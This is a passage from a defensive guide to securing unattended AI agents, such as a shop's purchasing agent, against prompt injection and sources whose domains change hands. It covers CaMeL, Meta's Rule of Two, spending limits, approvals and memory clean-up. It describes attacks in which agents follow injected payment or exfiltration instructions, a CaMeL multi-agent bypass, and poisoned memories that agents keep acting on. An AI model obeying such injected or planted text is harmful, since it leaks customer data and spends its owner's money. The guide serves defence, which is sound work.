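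Suppose the online shop runs a second agent that buys stock and reads the wholesaler's feed of special offers each night. If the feed offers a coffee grinder for less than $30, when it usually costs $40, the agent buys all the grinders on offer through the payment link beside the price. Assume that the agent's model never obeys instructions in the feed. The table shows what the shop could lose in one night.

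| What happens to the feed | No further protection | Ownership check | $1,200 spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new registrant adds an instruction to pay another account | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A new registrant offers 500 grinders at $18 and keeps the money | $9,000 | $0 | $1,200 |
| An intruder with a stolen publishing login makes the same offer | $9,000 | $9,000 | $1,200 |

The spending limit should come first, because it works however the false price got into the feed. But only the ownership check prevents the whole loss after a re-registration, and it takes just a few lookups a night. The check matters little if the agent summarises a blog for a person who will judge the summary. It matters much more if the agent spends money because of a number it cannot confirm elsewhere, since the publisher's identity is then most of the reason to believe that number.

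Government advice supports both kinds of protection. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends that agents consider how trustworthy each data source is and that operators confirm critical facts against several sources. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The purchasing agent's work would not fit that description until its owner had greatly reduced its powers.

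### Fixed instructions instead of "fetch and follow"

An agent's owner can pin a file, so that the agent follows a reviewed copy until a person approves a new version. Moltbook's setup let agents follow a live file instead.

Some publishers have good reasons to direct visiting agents, for example to slow them down when a site is busy. The agent's owner can allow this by letting the publisher choose from a short menu. For a discussion site, the menu might contain "normal", "slow down" and "closed", each with steps stored on the owner's machine. Ordinary software reads the publisher's choice and rejects anything not on the menu. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar design, the action selector, in which a model can only choose from a list of predefined actions.

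If the agent accepts only a fixed set of answers from a source, a new publisher can't invent tasks, but it can still choose the most inconvenient answer, such as "closed" every day. The main drawback of pinning a copy of a source's instructions is delay, because the old instructions stay in force until someone can review a change. That is usually safer than following new ones that nobody has reviewed, unless the old ones send the agent to an address that has since lapsed.

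### Passing on only named fields

The purchasing agent needs a product code and a price from each offer. If the feed has a regular format, ordinary software can extract them and discard the rest. No model reads the page, so a prompt injection in it has no effect.

If the offers are written as prose, a model has to read them. That model should have no tools, and the software should accept nothing from it except a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. A free-text field such as "seller's notes" could carry an instruction to the next model.

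Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this approach to an assistant that recommends products. A separate model session reads each customer review and marks it against fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary software can then combine the marks. A hostile review can result in top marks for its own product, but it cannot change how the assistant reads the other reviews. The purchasing agent can likewise read each offer separately, so that text in a kettle listing can't change the price the agent reads for a grinder.

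Extraction loses any detail the agent's owner did not think to include. An offer might apply only to damaged stock, and if extraction dropped that condition, the agent would buy damaged grinders at what looked like a bargain price. The extraction software can also fail when a publisher changes the page layout. If that happens with nobody present, the agent should skip that night's purchase instead of using a more powerful model to interpret the new page.

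A false number in the correct format still gets through. The shop can reject any price far from the usual one, or compare each price with another supplier's. The comparison helps only if the two suppliers set their prices independently, since two sites that copy the same feed will contain the same error.

### Separating planning from reading

Some tasks need more flexibility than a list of fields allows. For these, the agent's owner can divide the work between a planner, which chooses the actions, and a reader, which processes outside text but has no tools. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. The planner never receives the outside text. It refers to the reader's results by name, such as "price 1", and ordinary software fills in the values when the planner calls a tool.

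An injection therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can change what goes into an existing step. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails the day's schedule to its user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

A simpler version uses one model and takes away its tools before it reads anything untrusted. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used proof-checking software to establish when this prevents leaks. The proof compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys outside text. If the real agent has permanently lost every tool an injection could use before it first reads untrusted text, an injection cannot make it reveal anything the imaginary one would not. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single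 tool call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

The order of steps matters. If an agent reads a hostile email and loses its email tool one step later, it can send a private message in between.

This method suits an agent that reads sources and reports to its owner, but not the purchasing agent, which has to place orders after it reads the offers. Dongol's result also covers only leaks, so it doesn't protect against a bad purchase.

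Plans made in advance can break when circumstances change. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that even a missing software component can stop a fixed plan. If the agent uses the error message to make a new plan, outside text can influence that plan. A person could check the new plan, but an unattended agent usually has to stop and wait for that check.

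### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this separation with a record of where each value came from. With CaMeL, the shop's purchase would work like this:

1. The owner asks for grinders when the price falls below $30. The planner sees this request and the list of tools, and writes a short program.
2. The program fetches the offers and gives them to the reader, which returns a price.
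3. The interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, labels this price as coming from the feed. It labels the product code and the payee as coming from the owner.
4. Before placing the order, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's rules, which require the product code and the payee to come from the owner.

If hostile text makes the reader return a bank account number, the number is still labeled as coming from the feed, so the interpreter blocks payment to that account.

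*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter example, in which an agent may not send money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would block every purchase by the shop's agent, because the total depends on the listed price. The owner would have to exempt the amount and set a spending limit instead. The feed would still determine whether the program buys anything, so CaMeL can protect the choice of payee but cannot verify that the bargain is real.

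CaMeL checks these rules while the program runs, so an unattended plan can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before the agent uses any tool, and a plan that breaks a rule goes back to the planner for repair. The check has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

The rules take work to write. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related system whose rules for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields. An audit initially found 18 problems, including missing limits on where data could go. A shop with one purchasing tool would need far fewer rules but could make the same mistakes.

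#### Results and costs

These designs are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks with comparable task performance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues mention a drop of up to 30% in completed tasks for CaMeL and similar systems. They argue that such comparisons are unfair because the protected agent gets no human help, while the unprotected one acts as if a person had approved everything.

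Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. They compared a basic agent, which needs approval for every consequential action, with three agents that need it only when an action breaks a rule about the origin or confidentiality of data. One of the three is the basic agent with these labels added. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, also hides untrusted text from the planner. Prudentia, the researchers' own design, builds on FIDES by giving the planner the rules, so that it can look for a plan that needs no approval. With GPT-5 as the model, the results were:

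| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The column without approvals matters most for an unattended agent. Prudentia completed about as many tasks alone as the basic agent did with a person available throughout, but more than a quarter of the tasks failed or needed a person. The researchers assumed that the labels were correct and that a person would reject any hostile action.

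The AgentDojo benchmark probably makes fixed plans look more useful than they are. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or rules, and its attacks do not adapt to the defence.

The extra protection costs little on simple tasks. With the older GPT-4o, a banking task cost 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Agents that operate a computer through its screen cost more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 such tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, or about 32 cents and $4.47 per task. The protected agents could try each task up to five times, so part of this cost comes from repeated attempts.

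#### Where the protection breaks down

CaMeL can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to also email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the data to the outsider.

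The researchers propose sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. In their tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The protected agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

A partial copy of CaMeL may not work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that checked commands against fixed rules but lacked CaMeL's full interpreter and separate reader. It found no measurable reduction in attacks on most of the models tested. The result applies only to that version, but an owner should check that a product described as "CaMeL-style" keeps outside text away from the planner.

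### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick way to find agents with too much power. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent may have at most two of these three abilities in one session: reading untrusted content, accessing sensitive data or systems, and making changes or communicating externally. A shop's purchasing agent has all three, because it reads a public feed, has access to the shop's records and payment account, and places orders.

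The agent's owner could remove C by having the agent draft orders for a person to place. The owner could remove B by giving the agent no payment account or private records, and having it publish only a list of bargains. Removing A means accepting offers only from trustworthy sources. Meta's examples include an email assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders, and a coding agent that filters its data by author.

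An agent that drops property A by accepting input only from trusted senders needs ownership checks. If a trusted sender's address passes to a stranger, the agent has all three properties again, even though nobody has changed its setup. A signed feed reduces this risk.

The rule applies to one session at a time, so the agent's owner might let it read the feed in one session and place orders in the next. That works only if the agent's notes don't carry text from the feed into the new session.

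Meta acknowledges that its Agents Rule of Two is hard to apply to background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and most unattended agents run this way. It plans to study whether other AI systems could supervise them. The rule also covers only the worst effects of prompt injection, not misinformation, so an agent that reads untrusted content and can publish can still post a false price, even if it has no access to private data or sensitive systems.

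### Limits on connections, credentials and spending

OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else makes a separate decision. For the purchasing agent, that might be spending the whole balance of a card or sending every customer record to a stranger. The agent's owner can reduce both effects with limits outside the model.

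*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why the operating system is a good place to enforce some of these limits. A hostile instruction can be worded in any way, but to carry it out on the machine, the agent has to start a program or open a connection. The operating system can block either action without interpreting the text.

Network limits are weaker against a source's new owner because the allowlist has to include the source's address. If the model can add text to the address it requests, it can send private data to the new owner without violating the allowlist. The fetching software should therefore request only the exact address saved in the setup, although this prevents the agent from following useful links to new sites.

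The agent's credentials should cover only its task and expire soon after the task ends. The joint government guidance illustrates the risk of broader access with an invented procurement agent that can reach finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's name. The records look normal because a trusted account carried out every action.

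OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the bank or payment service should enforce the spending limit. Stating the limit in the agent's instructions is not enough. The limit should cover total spending as well as each order, since 30 orders of $400 in one night would cost $12,000.

For an unattended agent, how the limit resets matters as much as its size. If a $1,200 allowance renews every week, a hostile source could cost the shop $4,800 during its owner's four-week holiday. A prepaid balance of $1,200 that only a person can refill limits the loss to $1,200 however long the owner is away. With a prepaid balance, though, the agent may run out of money during a busy month, and the shop may then run out of stock.

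A spending limit does not cover every kind of commitment. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

### Approval when nobody is there

Human approval works best for actions that are rare and have serious consequences, because people who get frequent requests start approving them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues describe a way to reduce the number of requests: if an email contains ten tasks, a person can approve its text once instead of approving ten separate actions. For a live feed, that approval should cover only the text the person read, not later versions.

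A person's approval should also cover an exact action, not just the use of a tool. Dongol describes an agent whose user approves a reply to an email, but the approval allows one use of the email tool with any content. An injection makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the software blocks the real reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, the agent can't use it to send the private data. The purchasing agent's owner should likewise approve the exact number of grinders, price, payee and total.

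Even a careful person may approve something harmful. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent's request to install a malicious package that looks relevant. People often follow online repair instructions without checking them, so the request needs to include evidence the reviewer can verify, such as the package's publisher.

When nobody answers an approval request, the software should treat the silence as a refusal. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Requests should expire, because a price that was correct on Friday night may be wrong by Monday. An agent that handles urgent work needs someone on call or a safe action it can take alone, such as pausing sales of a product instead of changing its price.

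### The purchasing agent before and after

Suppose the shop's owner originally gave the purchasing agent broad powers and then redesigned it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Read the wholesaler's offers and follow its buying advice | Buy 40 listed products when their prices fall below the shop's targets |
| What the model receives | The whole feed, plus sales and customer records | One offer at a time |
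| What the model can do | Use any of the agent's tools | Return a product code and a price |
| Network access | Any address | The saved feed address and the payment service, through ordinary software |
| Payee | Anyone, including through a link in the feed | The wholesaler's saved bank account |
| Quantity | The model decides | Up to four weeks' sales, calculated from the shop's records |
| Spending limit | $20,000 a month on a company card | $400 an order, from a $1,200 prepaid balance |
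| Approval | None | Orders over $400, prices more than 30% below the last one a person confirmed, and new payees |
| Customer records the model could leak | 8,000 | None |
| Largest payment loss before a person acts | $20,000 a month | $1,200 |

After the redesign, ordinary software makes the purchase and the model only reads the offers. If the wholesaler provided a regular data file, the shop wouldn't need a model at all. The joint guidance advises organisations to consider such alternatives for repetitive tasks.

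Suppose a stranger registers the wholesaler's lapsed domain and the ownership check misses it. The stranger lists grinders at $18, which is 55% below the usual $40, so the software holds the order for approval. The next night the stranger lists them at $29, which is only 27.5% below. The shop sells three grinders a week, so the software orders 12 for $348.

The payment goes to the real wholesaler's bank account, so the stranger receives nothing and the shop can probably get its money back. If a dishonest buyer had bought the wholesaler's company and its bank account along with the domain, that buyer could keep the payments until the $1,200 ran out.

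The software must compare each price with the last one a person confirmed, not with the previous night's. Otherwise, a stranger could cut the price by 30% a night, from $40 to $28 and then to $19.60, without triggering the check.

With the new design, the shop will sometimes miss a real bargain. If the wholesaler really offered grinders at $18 and sold out before the owner replied, the shop would miss out on saving $264 on 12 grinders. It would have to miss about 34 such offers to lose as much as the false offer of 500 grinders could have cost it in one night.

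These limits control what the agent buys, but a false price can also stop it from buying. If the stranger lists every grinder at $60, the agent places no orders and the shop may run out, so the owner also needs an alert for unusually long gaps between purchases.

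## Responding when a source changes hands, and retiring sources safely

Spending limits and narrow permissions cap the damage a hostile source can do, but the agent may still have copied text from the source into its notes or revealed a password to whoever runs the source. The agent's owner then has to clean up, and doing so hastily can destroy evidence of what happened.

Suppose the online shop's nightly agent reads the wholesaler's price feed without checking a signature. The wholesaler's site goes offline on 7 April 2027, and a stranger registers the domain on 20 May. On the morning of 24 May, an employee notices the domain's new creation date. By then the agent has read the stranger's file on four nights.

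### Quarantine and evidence

The employee quarantines the feed and pauses the agent's scheduled tasks until someone has checked the agent's memory. The quarantine has to cover every agent that reads the feed and every other route to the domain, including search results and allowlist entries.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises making forensic copies before containing an incident. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping ongoing harm first and says containment should be reversible. The employee can satisfy both by blocking the feed, then copying the evidence, and only then deleting anything. Blocking the feed destroys nothing on the agent's machine, and the shop can lift the block if it turns out that the wholesaler re-registered the domain itself.

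The copy should include the stranger's file, the agent's memory, its task list and settings, the log of tool calls and the model's raw output. Rerunning the agent cannot replace a missing log because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, a model does not generally produce exactly the same output twice.

### The last good copy

Next, the employee looks for the newest copy that predates any possible takeover. A later copy may look normal but still be unsafe, because harm from a new owner can take months to be discovered, as it did with polyfill.io.

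| What happened | Last copy to treat as good |
|---|---|
| Expiry and re-registration | The last one fetched before the site went offline |
| Auction before deletion | The last one fetched before the registration expired |
| Sale | The last one fetched before the buyer took control |
| Abandoned hosting | The last one fetched before the errors began |
| Hijacked settings or stolen login | The last one the publisher confirms as its own |

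For the shop, that is the price file from the night of 6 April. When the date is uncertain, the earliest plausible one is safest. It may mean spending some time on harmless sessions, but a date that is too late leaves hostile sessions unexamined.

### What the agent read and did

The employee then goes through the log from that date onward, using the Isle of Man centre's questions as a checklist: which sessions were involved, what content the agent retrieved, which records it opened, which tools it called, whether it sent data out, and whether any settings changed.

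Suppose the log shows 212 price changes, 31 draft replies and one request to an unfamiliar address. The shop can restore the prices and correct the drafts before anyone sends them. The request will take more work to deal with because the agent may have included customer data in it. If it did, the shop may have to notify customers or a regulator, and the deadlines can be short, so the shop should get legal advice that day.

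The review should also cover anyone who relied on the agent's work. If the purchasing agent ordered stock based on the false prices, its log and memory need the same check.

### Why blocking the source may not end the problem

An agent can keep acting on a stranger's text after losing access to the page it came from. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories through outside documents, then tested the models in new sessions without those documents. When a false memory came back into the context, models took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests that involved agent actions.

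Models differed greatly in how often they stored the false memory. GPT-5.5 stored it in up to 99.8% of tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 15 of the 200 tests aimed at agent actions. All these models now have successors, so the rates are less useful than the finding that the effect can outlast the document.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same persistence with web pages, over 20 later rounds of unrelated tasks. Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but 3% to 15% when it condensed its experience into shorter notes. The researchers exposed each agent to the hostile page several times, so the experiment does not show how often a single reading is enough.

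A bad entry in an agent's memory can also grow stronger. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes how an agent may record a harmful action as a success if the action goes unpenalised. After four nights without complaints, the shop's agent might note that the new feed "worked well".

#### Cleaning the memory

Asking the agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. When hostile content had entered the memory, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time, but they did so without losing any of the good memories they needed to keep only 56.1% of the time. This second rate ranged from 21% to 93% across the combinations.

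The clean-up request did not identify the bad entry, so an agent's owner who knows the source and the dates should be able to do better. Chen and colleagues judged each repair by what remained in storage and ignored the agent's account of it, and an owner should do the same.

Searching the memory for the source's name or wording can miss entries, because an agent may rewrite a page in its own words, after which the note reads like any other (*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, 2026). A record of where each entry came from helps. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a memory format with such a record, compared seven recovery procedures. Deleting entries by their recorded source did best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. No automatic procedure could repair an entry that mixed a hostile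 instruction with a useful fact, so a person has to review such entries.

The owner should delete bad entries or filter them out, because labelling them may have no effect. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company rule and its replacement. None enforced the withdrawal of the old rule in every case. Two returned both rules and ranked the old one higher, though one of them did so only with its default filter switched off.

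Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, since nothing in the context showed which rule was outdated. The rate was zero when the memory system withheld withdrawn records. The records were a company's own old rules, so the study also applies to notes that were correct until a source changed hands.

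For the shop, the simplest repair is to restore the agent's memory from before 20 May and add back any useful notes from the last four days by hand. If the takeover had lasted months, that would lose too much, and someone would have to review the entries session by session. The employee also compares the agent's periodic checklist, timed commands, settings and installed skills with the last approved versions, since any of them could send the agent back to the stranger's site.

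### Credentials and a new approval

The shop revokes every credential the agent could have exposed in the affected sessions, even if the log shows no leak. It should revoke credentials that can move money without waiting for the rest of the review. The employee makes the changes from a separate account and ends any open sessions, because a new password does not always close them. The agent gets new credentials only after its memory is clean.

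The shop's owner then telephones the wholesaler. If the wholesaler has moved to a new domain, the shop adds the new feed to its inventory as a new source, with separate saved records and tests, and deletes the old address everywhere. If the domain has gone to a legitimate buyer, the shop's owner has to decide whether to trust that buyer. If an intruder has stolen a login, the shop needs the wholesaler to confirm both that it is back in control and that the current content is its own.

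The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with extra monitoring. The agent could spend its first week back proposing price changes for a person to make.

### Stopping or carrying on with old data

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint government guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends both stopping in uncertain cases and keeping some functions running when others fail. The better choice depends on what would be lost if the agent stopped.

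If an agent sends a shop owner a daily summary of trade news and one of its sources changes hands, the agent can drop that source or stop altogether. The shop owner can read the news elsewhere, so the agent has no reason to use the source's old articles or risk using new ones.

A second agent uses a weather forecast to control the heating in a greenhouse with $20,000 worth of seedlings. Suppose there is a 5% chance of frost tonight, and frost would kill all the seedlings if the heating were off. An old forecast would miss one frost in five, and heating all night regardless of the weather would cost an extra $60.

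| If the forecast source is in quarantine | Expected extra cost tonight |
|---|---|
| The agent stops and the heating goes off | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| The agent uses the last good forecast | 1% × $20,000 = $200 |
| A thermostat heats the greenhouse whatever the forecast | $60 |

Stopping is the worst choice here. Using the old forecast is better, but it becomes less reliable every day. The thermostat is the best fallback because it is cheap and does not depend on any outside source. The owner of an agent that would cause harm by stopping should find a similar fallback, test it in advance and have ordinary software switch to it.

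If there is no such fallback, old data needs an age limit. The shop might sell at its last confirmed prices for three days and then pause sales of the products whose prices change fastest. The owner has to choose the limit beforehand, because the agent may need it when nobody is there.

### Trust with an end date

An agent's owner can give every inventory entry an end date and name a person to renew it. If that person does not renew the entry in time, ordinary software quarantines the source. The joint guidance recommends expiry timers when one agent delegates authority to another, and warns that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. The same reasoning applies to a decision to trust a website.

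To renew an entry, the named person confirms that the same publisher still runs the source, reads the current content and checks that the agent still needs it. A reasonable starting point is to renew every month for sources that the agent obeys or installs software from, every three months for sources of data it acts on, and every year for anything it only summarises. With four sources in the first group, five in the second and three in the third, that makes 71 renewals a year, or about 12 hours' work at ten minutes each.

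For an agent with 500 sources, renewing each one every three months would take over 300 hours a year. Its owner would do better to remove sources the agent rarely uses and renew low-risk ones less often.

An end date limits how long a mistake can last if the daily record checks miss a takeover or stop working. The checks are still necessary because an end date does not detect a takeover. If a source changes hands at a random point in a three-month term, the next renewal is on average about six weeks away, and an agent that polls every half hour would read the source about 2,200 times before then.

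### When the named person has left

The joint guidance tells organisations to define who owns the risk of an AI system, but a named owner can resign, fall ill or die. Every source needs a deputy owner, and reminders should go to a mailbox both people can read. When an employee leaves, their manager should reassign their sources on the day the company closes their accounts.

If neither person answers, silence must not count as renewal. A workable sequence would be:

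1. Two weeks before the end date, the software reminds the named person and the deputy.
2. On the end date, it quarantines the source and switches the agent to its fallback.
3. A week later, it alerts whoever is responsible for the business or building that the agent serves.
4. After 30 days without an answer, it stops the agent and suspends its credentials.

The greenhouse needs an exception to the last step because its thermostat has to stay on even if the agent loses everything else. The agent should never be able to renew a source or appoint a new person itself.

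A one-person business can name an accountant or a relative as the deputy and give them written instructions for switching the agent off. In a larger company, the finance department can help find forgotten agents by asking who is responsible for each recurring payment to an AI provider.

### How a publisher should close a source

A publisher can prevent much of this work by retiring its addresses carefully. Before closing a feed, it should check the server's logs to see how many programs still request it. It can then announce the closing date and any new address several months ahead, in the feed itself, by email to known subscribers and on its main website. Posting the notice in several places matters because an unattended agent may read the one in the feed without telling anyone.

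On the closing date, the publisher replaces the content with a clear final status. For a web address, the standard reply is "410 Gone", which means the content has been removed and probably won't return. A "not found" or a timeout could be temporary, so a program may keep trying. If the publisher signs its feed, it should also sign a last entry stating that no more will follow. A subscriber's software can save that entry and reject anything that appears at the address later.

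The publisher should delete the DNS record before it gives up the hosting, so that the record never points to hosting the publisher no longer controls. ThaiCERT also advises organisations to remove the records of systems they no longer use. The publisher should also remove links to the retired source from its documentation, llms.txt files and software.

The domain should stay registered for as long as programs call it. Automatic renewal helps, but it fails if the payment card has expired. The registrar's warnings should go to an address on a different domain. A transfer lock makes the registrar refuse to move the name elsewhere until the registrant removes the lock. It protects against some thefts, but it does not prevent expiry, and a registrant who wants to sell can turn it off.

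### Taking over abandoned names to protect their callers

When a publisher has let a domain expire, someone else can sometimes register it to keep it from criminals. The usual method is sinkholing, which Bitsight used on the lapsed calendar domains.

The best-known case began when the .mobi registry moved its server for WHOIS, the forerunner of RDAP, to a new address. The old server's domain expired in December 2023. *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires* (Murphy, 2024) reports that the security company watchTowr registered the domain and received 2.5 million queries from 135,000 systems in less than a week. Some came from security tools. Certificate issuers could rely on WHOIS to decide who controlled a domain, so an attacker who registered the old server's domain could have obtained valid certificates for other people's .mobi sites.

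watchTowr worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that monitors internet threats. CyberInsider reported that Shadowserver's server now passes on the correct answers for .mobi domains. In Dark Reading's *For Just $20, Researchers Seize Part of Internet Infrastructure*, Shadowserver also urged anyone still using the old address to change it. Supplying correct answers protects callers at once, but it also hides the problem from them. A server that returned only errors would push more owners to fix their software, at the cost of breaking it first.

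According to watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, the case also led Google to propose that certificate issuers stop using WHOIS to check domain ownership.

watchTowr later registered more than 40 lapsed domains that hackers had used to control backdoors, the hidden access they leave on computers they have broken into. The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025) reported that over 4,000 backdoors were still calling these names, which cost as little as $20 each. The hackers had abandoned the domains, but anyone who bought them could have inherited access to the victims' computers.

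Shadowserver agreed to take ownership of these domains too. watchTowr's chief executive, Benjamin Harris, told Lyons that letting them expire again would be "the exact same careless disposal of infrastructure". Shadowserver runs its own registrar for malicious domains, the Registrar of Last Resort, and notifies victims for free, often through national response teams.

These totals are for systems and backdoors, so they do not show how many AI agents still call abandoned domains. Anyone who takes over a domain to protect its callers also receives their addresses and perhaps their data. An agent's owner who finds that a source's domain has lapsed should therefore tell the former publisher and either a national response team or Shadowserver, and leave the takeover to them.

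### Who should pay

The publisher pays to renew a domain, but if it lapses, most of the harm falls on the people whose programs still contact it. Renewing the old .mobi domain for $20 a year would have cost about a hundredth of a cent for each of the 135,000 systems that contacted it. Their owners would gladly have paid that, but most didn't know they depended on the domain, and nobody had a way to collect the money.

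A domain sold on the open market may go to a malicious buyer. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports Infoblox's estimate that one malicious group has spent over $7 million on expired domains and controls more than 10,000 domains. If the group bought them all this way, it paid roughly $700 for each, as much as 35 years of renewals at $20 a year. The estimate is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a trusted source's remaining traffic can be worth far more to a criminal than to the publisher who no longer wants it.

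The publisher should usually pay, because it knows what the name was for and can prevent the harm most cheaply. A company that closes a service could renew its .com name for ten years, the longest term available, for around $200, a small part of the cost of closing a business. Many callers would stop using the name within those ten years.

The same duty would be harder to justify for a volunteer who published a free holiday calendar and never promised to maintain it, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. In those cases, the businesses that profit from lapsed names could cover the cost. A charge of ten cents on each of the roughly 65,000 re-registrations a day would raise about $2.4 million a year, enough to keep nearly 119,000 names out of circulation at $20 each.

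Somebody would still have to choose those names from the millions that lapse every year. Request counts would help, but scanners and spammers inflate them, and a feed that only three agents read could matter more than one that thousands of programs fetch but don't use. The owners of those three agents know how much they depend on the feed, so they should be responsible for watching it and keeping a fallback ready.
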